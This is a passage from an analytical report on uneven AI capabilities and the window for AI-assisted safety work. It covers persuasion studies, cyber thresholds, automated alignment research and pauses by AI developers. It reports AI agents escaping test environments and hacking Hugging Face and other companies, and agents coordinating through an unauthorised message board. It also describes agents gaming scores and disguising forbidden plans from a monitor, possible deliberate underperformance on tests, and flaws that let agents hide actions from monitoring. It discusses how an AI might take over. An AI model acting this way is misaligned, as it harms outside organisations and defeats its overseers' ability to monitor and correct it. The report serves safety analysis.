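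| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Their average rose by only about one point, which could be chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the AI average once the researchers had allowed for luck.

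The AI seems to have won by writing quickly. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the experiments, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Like the chess programs, the AI made up for having no advantage in skill with a strength that people lack.

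In the fourth experiment, the AI and professional canvassers tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. But the effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

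So AI has passed human experts at one form of persuasion, but not at the kind of manipulation that a takeover would probably require. The participants were strangers who had agreed to talk, and the political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. An AI trying to influence a minister or a laboratory's security staff would first have to get their attention and trust, but it might be able to talk to them every day.

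### How general were these models?

AI developed the dangerous abilities while it still fell short at much ordinary work. The table lists the cyber results alongside findings on general competence.

| 2026 | Cyber-attack | General competence |
|---|---|---|
| April–May | Mythos Preview finishes an attack that would take a person about 20 hours | 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours on software tasks, but only about three hours at 80% reliability |
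| September | OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra Critical | Astra scores 41.4% at automating workflows with several steps |
| November–December | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds in 12 of 12 attempts on Zero Energy | It does not meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee |

AI research ability also lagged. When Anthropic assessed Opus 5 in July, it judged that the model was "not close to substituting for" its research scientists and engineers and had not crossed its threshold for a dramatic acceleration of research. It considered the model's research ability comparable to Claude Mythos 5's. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model OpenAI released that met even the High threshold for self-improvement, nine months after OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. However, the companies chose each threshold separately, so the order in which models met them partly reflects how high the companies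 set them.

In February 2026, Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, argued that there might never be an "AGI moment". He expected systems that would be "extremely stupid and weak in some ways and dangerous in the wrong hands", according to Das's *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills*. Developments in cybersecurity during the rest of the year supported his view, at least if OpenAI's rating is right. The AI results on persuasion also support it, because they pool six models, including ChatGPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, whose general abilities were well below those of the leading models at the end of 2026.

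The models that are best at cyber-attack are also among the best at nearly everything else, so cyber ability is not necessarily an isolated spike. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, was near the top of Epoch AI's index of overall ability. METR's results for Mythos Preview allow a rough test. The model's time-horizon curve, with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and the slope calculated earlier, gives a 45% chance of success on a 20-hour task. AISI observed success rates on this attack of 30% with one version of the model and 60% with the next. The model was therefore about as good at this attack as its performance on other technical tasks of that length would suggest.

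This comparison is loose because METR's tasks include some cybersecurity, the 16 hours is only a lower bound, and the 20 hours is an estimate. But cyber and software abilities have also improved at similar rates. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could do with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, and it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the cyber trend, and AISI could not tell whether this was the start of a faster one.

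A 32-step attack also requires the agent to plan, keep track of what it has learned and recover from mistakes, all of which are useful in other long technical projects. The simulations are therefore evidence that AI's minimum level of competence is rising across digital technical work. They provide much less evidence about judgement, physical work or learning on the job, where AI could remain weak.

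Two other models show that cyber ability can diverge somewhat from general ability. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse them. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, is close to Claude Fable 5 at much general work but weaker at cyber-attack and dangerous biology. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz attributes this partly to Anthropic avoiding relevant training.

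Both companies seem to have changed the dangerous ability by choosing what to train on. But GPT-6 Cyber started from one of the most general models, which fits what Morris and colleagues expect, that a higher floor makes dangerous spikes more likely. Nobody has shown that a model with poor general abilities could be trained to the same level in cyber-attack alone.

A dangerous ability can also mature before AGI without any spike. If every ability improves at the same pace, the first threshold crossed is the one closest to current abilities. A model may need only the skill of a strong professional to do serious damage to poorly defended networks, while stricter definitions of AGI also require memory, perception and many other abilities. This difference in requirements, plus some extra training on code and security, best explains the cyber results.

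### Tools that do only biology

Biological design tools come much closer to excelling in one narrow area and nothing else. They learn from data about proteins or genes rather than mainly from ordinary text. The best-known example of these specialised models is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It does in minutes what could take a laboratory months, but it can't do unrelated tasks such as writing an email. If a tool like this became able to design something dangerous, it would still have almost no general competence.

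Someone with a weapon design still has to obtain materials, build the weapon and test it, and most of the novices in the Hong trial failed at basic versions of such tasks. A narrow tool is therefore most dangerous in the hands of people who already have those skills, because it supplies the one ability they lack, as in the example of a plan with a single weak step.

General models may reduce the need for such people by operating the tools and explaining the results. Hong and colleagues mention Biomni Lab, a system with specialised biological training that makes fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing laboratory instructions. Sequence analysis was one of the areas where the models in their trial gave people inadequate help.

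The boundary between narrow tools and general models is also becoming less clear. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) includes tests of a specialised life-science model on predicting what proteins do and on laboratory troubleshooting. It also covers cybersecurity and self-improvement, so OpenAI evidently doesn't assume that a model built for biology is harmless elsewhere. A university group that releases a protein model may have no comparable thresholds.

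### What domain thresholds miss

A threshold provides no warning about an ability it doesn't cover. Persuasion is not among the three domains in OpenAI's latest system card, although it is the ability in which AI has most clearly beaten experts. A company can still act without a formal threshold. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its cyber abilities, even though its scaling policy did not require it to. But outsiders can't count on a company to do this when it hasn't committed to it.

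Testing each domain separately can also miss dangerous combinations of abilities. Suppose an AI falls just short of the threshold for cyber-attack because it can't break through a well-protected login page. If it is good at persuasion, it may talk an employee into revealing a password. It could then carry out the attack even though every $c_d$ is below its $\tau_d$.

Single domains can be too broad as well. *SoK* (2026), a paper on the security of critical infrastructure, argues that some attack techniques may transfer from ordinary computer networks to the systems that run industrial equipment. Using them effectively would still take knowledge of the equipment's communication protocols, the physical process, its safety limits and the particular site. A model could therefore deserve a Critical rating for its work on browsers and still be unable to shut down a power station. Mythos Preview's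 success at Cooling Tower suggests this gap may be closing, but a simulation can't include every peculiarity of a real plant.

Tests also quickly become too easy. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had success rates near 100% on the longest tasks in AISI's set of narrower cyber challenges, even with a tight limit on how much they could write. Only six of those tasks would take a person eight hours or more. AISI then expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for at least several months, but the new models solved it the first time they tried. A perfect score shows that a model has passed some level, but not by how much.

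OpenAI's ratings have a similar ceiling because Critical is the top level. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2 Astra all have the same cyber rating, although OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber beats GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks. Further progress will not change the rating, even if it greatly changes what an attacker could do.

Low scores are also hard to interpret, because they may understate what a model can do. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. He worries that a model might deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, although the slight fall in GPT-6.2 Astra's biology scores is not evidence that it did so. Scores can also be too low because a test stops too early. AISI found that models kept making progress on its simulated networks up to the limit of 100 million tokens, so a lower limit would have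 made them look less dangerous than they were.

The companies try to allow for this by giving the higher rating when they are unsure. In August, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out Critical, and Anthropic "treats" Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which is weaker than saying that the model has demonstrated them. This is a sensible safety policy, but it makes the ratings harder to use as evidence of when an ability arrived, because a precautionary rating may come before the ability does and a confident one may require weeks of testing.

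The thresholds can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes changes to its thresholds for automating AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. If a company reports that one year's model is below a threshold and the next year's is above it, the two results are comparable only if the threshold stayed the same. OpenAI's move from High to Critical in seven months also reflects how much it tested and how cautious it chose to be, as well as how much the models improved.

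## Would an early dangerous ability close the window for safety work?

The window for safety work opens when AI can do the safety work that people need from it, and closes when AI can first cause irreversible harm. AI became good at attacking computer networks while it still fell short of most definitions of AGI. Such an early dangerous ability is a problem for anyone counting on the window, because it brings irreversible harm closer and may not help AI do the safety work any sooner.

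### A window of minus three years

Suppose AI could cause irreversible harm by three routes, which open in years 3, 5 and 7. Safety work needs three abilities, which arrive in years 2, 4 and 6. One route to harm is enough to close the window, but the window opens only when the last of the needed abilities arrives. If the harm dates are $h_j$ and the dates of the helpful abilities are $s_i$, the length is

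$$W=\min_j h_j-\max_i s_i=3-6=-3$$

and the window never opens. If the abilities in each group had arrived together at their average date, the dangers would have come in year 5 and the help in year 4, leaving a window of one year. The average pace is the same in both cases. The four-year difference comes from the spread, because the first danger arrives two years before the average of its group and the last helpful ability two years after the average of its own.

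The result depends heavily on whether safety work really needs all three abilities.

| What safety work needs from AI | Window opens | Window closes | Length in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three abilities | Year 6 | Year 3 | −3 |
| Any two, with people doing the rest | Year 4 | Year 3 | −1 |
| Any one | Year 2 | Year 3 | +1 |

If any one dangerous ability is enough to cause harm and any one helpful ability is enough to advance safety work, the spread in when abilities arrive does no damage overall, because the first helpful ability arrives as early relative to the other helpful ones as the first dangerous ability does relative to the other dangerous ones.

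If the window's length is negative, people have to do some of the safety work while irreversible harm is already possible, but a catastrophe isn't certain. With a window of −3 years and a 5% chance of catastrophe in each of those years, the chance of one before the last safety ability arrives is $1-0.95^3$, or about 14%. At 20% a year, it is about 49%. So the risk after year 3 matters as much as the date.

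### Could an AI solve alignment without being able to rebel?

*Alignment* is the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. Joe Rogero, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, doubts that an AI could be capable enough to solve alignment and still too weak to rebel. He was responding to a thought experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, imagined AIs that outdo the best human experts at AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other research that needs only a computer.

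Rogero thinks that AIs like these, which would also be fast and widely used, might already be able to take over the world. They would probably notice if their own goals differed from people's, since their job would be to think hard about AI motives. An AI that was good at reconciling conflicts in human instructions would also be good at working out what it wanted itself. Even if some level of ability were useful without being dangerous, he expects developers to miss it or race past it.

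If the last ability that safety work needs is also enough for a takeover, AI becomes dangerous no later than it becomes able to do that work. There is then no window for safety work, even if AI's abilities develop evenly.

Greenblatt largely accepts this for a complete handover. If people deferred to AIs on all safety work, he says, those AIs could take over almost by definition. But he thinks people could get a lot of useful work out of weaker AIs while keeping them under control, even if the AIs were misaligned and knew it. The aim of that work would be to make later AIs trustworthy enough for a handover. Rogero is worried about the first row of the table, while Greenblatt hopes for something like the last.

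Greenblatt also assumes that no ability the research requires will lag far behind the others. In that case, AIs only just good enough for a handover need not be wildly superhuman in general. If one ability did lag, the others would be far beyond human level by the time it caught up, as in the earlier invented case of five abilities. He thinks such a lag is unlikely, at least if developers try to improve the capability profile. The poor judgement of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested is evidence against him for now. But Fable 5.2 started from a better research design a few months later, so the gap may not last.

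Their other disagreements are mostly about alignment rather than ability. Greenblatt thinks AIs at this level are reasonably likely not to plot against people even by default, so an AI that could rebel might not try. Rogero thinks today's models, to the extent that they have goals at all, are misaligned, and that this is unlikely to change. He also thinks partial progress on alignment makes powerful AI hardly any safer until someone has very nearly solved the whole problem. Greenblatt has a lower target, an AI that reliably pursues the intended aims while it does safety research, even if it doesn't share human values completely. If that target is enough, early and limited help is worth much more.

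If AI progress is uneven, Toner thinks people who want to use AI for safety research, or for defence against cyber-attacks and biological weapons, should push these uses as hard as they can now, in the hope that they become some of AI's strengths. If all abilities rose together, these people could reasonably wait for better models.

Both parts of her advice help in the invented case. If extra effort brought the last safety ability forward from year 6 to year 4, the window would go from −3 years to −1. Better defences that blocked the first route to harm would also bring it to −1, because the next route opens in year 5. Neither change would open the window alone, but together they would open it for a year.

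Safety research and ordinary AI research need many of the same skills, so an AI that designs better experiments can make its successors more capable as well as safer. More capable successors would bring the dangers sooner. AI is already speeding up AI development to some extent. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

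### What automated safety researchers can do

Some direct evidence now supports Greenblatt's hope that limited AI can help. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known alignment failures to fix, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (caving in to what the user believes). The agents had to fix these failures in much smaller, freely available models.

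Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper. If an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, received a score, shared the result with the others and tried again. Agents were not allowed to use a stronger model to produce training data, and they never saw the test questions.

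Each failure had three to five tests. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had covered:

$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

A model that went from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method scored zero if it left even one test result unimproved. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

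The agents made progress on all ten failures. In every case, their top method also beat the untrained model on a test they had not optimised for, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents had only one test to optimise for, the gains did not generalise. Their success therefore depended a good deal on people choosing several different tests for each failure.

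For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150. But the researchers submitted one idea without being able to test and revise it, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The agents also did no better when they started from a human idea, which suggests that people's main contribution here was the tests.

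The experiment that comes closest to testing this window used a weaker AI to align a slightly stronger one. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on Epoch AI's index, to fix ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 produced a model that scored 65% on a simulated audit of its behaviour, using only about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

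That is impressive, but the agent was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the 65%, and the audit covered only the ten chosen failures. The early version had also already received some alignment training. The two models were only two index points apart, which is about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether an AI could align a successor far more capable than itself.

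A monitor caught agents breaking the rules in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most often, they resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Some imitated the format of the tests or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the reported methods came from these attempts. Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

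### Work that nobody can score

All ten failures had good tests before the agents began. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that new or rare failures may have no such tests, and that some may appear only when an AI has been working for days. In those cases, agents could make few attempts, so alignment might improve more slowly than general ability, where feedback comes faster.

Even with plenty of attempts, people may be unable to tell whether a result is right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment, from tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment on today's AI implies about more advanced AI. People can't put a possibly misaligned AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they rely on indirect evidence,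 such as honesty tests.

Another is combining the evidence. Suppose three tests would each miss a deceptive AI 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. If they share a flaw that makes them miss the same AIs, all three will miss it one time in ten. In that case, a safety report that assumes independence would understate the risk a hundredfold, even though each individual result was correct.

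Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to find in research done by AIs, because training rewards AIs for work that people approve of and so leaves in the errors that people don't notice. Copies of one model may also share the same blind spots, and their arguments may become too complicated for people to follow. Other sciences can usually correct mistakes as further results come in, but in alignment the first clear sign of a mistake could be a catastrophe.

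This argument doesn't assume that the AIs are sabotaging the work, so keeping them under control, as Greenblatt proposes, would not be enough. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two possible remedies. Developers could train AIs on easier tasks and hope that good judgement carries over to harder ones, or they could split a hard task into parts that people can check. Neither remedy is ready, and splitting the task doesn't yet solve the problem of combining related evidence.

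AI can therefore already do some useful safety work, but it can't yet be trusted to judge whether a more advanced system is safe. In terms of the invented case, it has the ability that arrives in year 2 but not the one that arrives in year 6. A window for safety work may be open now if thorough work on known failures is enough to make the next generation of AI trustworthy, but it may not open for some time if safety also requires sound judgement about failures nobody has seen.

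### Three ways the window could close

The first route to irreversible harm might be misuse on a very large scale, which a capable person could carry out even if the model's weakest abilities were poor. This could happen while the developer's own copy of the same model was working safely on alignment research.

The window would also close if an AI could seize power and keep it, because continuing to use that AI for safety research would mean gambling on its goals. Seizing and keeping power probably requires even an AI's weakest abilities to be strong, so a jagged AI may become capable of it much later than it becomes useful to a criminal.

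Testing an AI for a dangerous ability could also cause harm directly, because developers have to let it use the ability somewhere and may be wrong about where its actions can reach. This could happen even if no criminal obtains the model and the AI doesn't seek power. Restricting the released model to trusted customers wouldn't prevent it, because the harm would occur before release.

### Tests that broke into real companies

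The main example is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI traced the activity mainly to an internal research model that it never intended to release, so withholding it from customers did not prevent the break-in.

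Two METR researchers and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a multi-day hack that the agents coordinated through an unauthorised shared message board. OpenAI had not enabled communication between agents in many of these models' training environments.

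Similar things happened elsewhere. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several cases from the same year:

- Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations.
- Google said that Gemini had hacked three companies in May during a test of its cyber abilities. In one case it guessed passwords, and in the other two it found passwords or other login details in a public repository.
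- Meta said that its Muse model had hacked another company after a configuration mistake by an outside testing firm gave it internet access.

Gemini's methods were very simple, and many people could have used them. The test became a real intrusion because the model had access to the outside world that it shouldn't have had, and a tendency to use it. A developer that waits until a model has exceptional cyber ability before securing its tests may therefore be too late.

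Anthropic's figure also shows how rare such failures can be. If each of its three breaches came from a single run, the rate was about one in 47,000. At that rate, a developer that did 1,000 runs would have about a 2% chance of seeing a breach. The true rate may be quite different, because a breach could involve several runs and most runs may have had no route to the internet. But developers do so many runs that even a very rare failure will probably happen eventually.

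### Does it matter that the harm was reversible?

These intrusions did not close the window, because the harm was reversible. They were serious crimes by human standards, but companies can replace stolen passwords and repair their systems. The intrusions are not proof that AI can already cause a catastrophe.

These incidents do show how slowly developers can find out what their models have done. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible. Google disclosed the May intrusions only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. If a test had caused irreversible harm, the harm might have been done before the people running the test knew about it.

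In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and says there may not be another. This is a personal and quite pessimistic view. Several companies have since had further warnings, and at least some changed what they were doing.

### How much time can withheld access buy?

A dangerous ability closes the window only if someone can use it to cause harm, so developers can keep the window open longer by controlling access. Anthropic has done this more than once. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on the company, reports that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that by the end of November the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. However, it had released Fable 5.2 and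 Mythos 5.2 earlier that month.

Withholding a model from the public while using it for safety research is close to ideal for preserving the window for safety work, because the model can help researchers without giving criminals the dangerous ability. The drawback is that only the developer's staff and a few partners can do the research. Outside researchers, who might spot mistakes that the developer has missed or would rather not find, have to work with older models.

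One company's restraint also works only until another developer releases something comparable. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right, one company's restraint can delay large-scale misuse by about a year at most, and probably much less. The delay would be longer if its rivals showed the same restraint.

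Access is harder to withhold inside the company, because someone has to train the model, test it and use it for research. The intrusions happened during that kind of work. UNN reports that Anthropic has also postponed the full internal deployment of one of its models, which at least addresses the risk from internal use.

### Can defenders keep up?

Defenders can use the same models as attackers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models.

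OpenAI's security tests in the autumn give some support to this. After an unreleased model used a configuration error to get limited internet access in September, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes its statement that the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They did so partly through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI said it found no easy way for the agents to do this without its monitors noticing, and that it had made the necessary repairs.

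One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. It could have let attackers run their own code on affected systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli released new versions after OpenAI told the tool's maintainers about the flaw. Here a dangerous ability made many people safer, including people who have never used OpenAI's models.

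The same case shows why defenders may be slow. A programmer had corrected the error in Brotli's source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but the maintainers had not released a new version. Even after they did, every company that used Brotli still had to install it. Getting an ability six months before attackers is enough for defenders who can repair the flaws it finds in three months, but not for a power station that takes two years to replace its software.

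This advantage may not extend to other dangerous domains. A company can fix a software flaw within days of learning about it, but it can't update people's immune systems, and a new vaccine has to go through trials. Defence against persuasion is even less certain, because nobody can simply fix how people respond to a long list of plausible claims. Toner's advice to work on defences early is therefore probably most valuable in biology, where defences take longest to build.

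Defensive AI also has to be trustworthy. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. If a company relies on AI to protect it from AI, a fault that the models share could disable both the safeguard and the warning that the safeguard has failed.

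### What happened to the pauses?

Developers have sometimes halted training or releases, which is their best answer to Rogero's claim that they would race past any safe level. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused its deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It paused training of its most capable models again in September and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October. On 28 September it also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

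Anthropic's delay was still in force in early December. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company postponed *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data, from November until at least January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that he wanted better security and alignment first. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continues, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following.

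Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The company's stock-market listing document, filed on 26 October, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. Tech Trenches sees that as a reason to believe the schedule did change, because a false statement there would carry legal risk. Independent evaluators have begun working inside the company, which could make future claims easier to verify.

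The timing of a pause matters as much as its length. In the invented case, suppose every developer stopped improving AI for a year. A pause in year 1 would delay every date by a year without lengthening the window, although people could use the extra year for their own research. A pause between years 2 and 3 would give researchers the first helpful ability for an extra year before the first danger arrived. If that ability is enough for safety work, the window would grow from one year to two. Amodei (2026) seeks this kind of benefit in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he argues for slower gains in ability so that risk prevention can keep up.

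Chen and colleagues' results suggest that a pause now could help in this way. But a single company's pause delays the first dangerous ability only if no rival reaches it sooner. Six weeks is also short, since at 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index it amounts to about 1.6 points.

Anthropic's other new rule is meant to address the problem that AI speeds up dangerous research along with safety research. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it to make later models more capable. According to Tech Trenches, safety, security and alignment work is exempt, so researchers can use the new model for that work first. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributes the shorter period to competitive pressure. The rule also relies on Anthropic's own judgment to separate the two kinds of research, which will often be difficult.

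Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman have proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to Lotz. Jaggedness makes such a limit hard to define. A model could stay within a limit on its overall level and still have one dangerous ability far above it. Separate limits for each ability would have to let AI become much better than people at the work that makes later systems safe.

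Whether six weeks is enough time depends on the kind of safety work. Six weeks is 1,008 hours, enough for about 16 consecutive runs like the one in which Sonnet 5 brought an early version of Opus 4.8 close to the released model's alignment score. That is enough time for a lot of research on problems that a computer can score, but very little for studying a failure that appears only after an AI has worked for weeks, or for deciding whether a hundred reassuring test results all share the same mistake.
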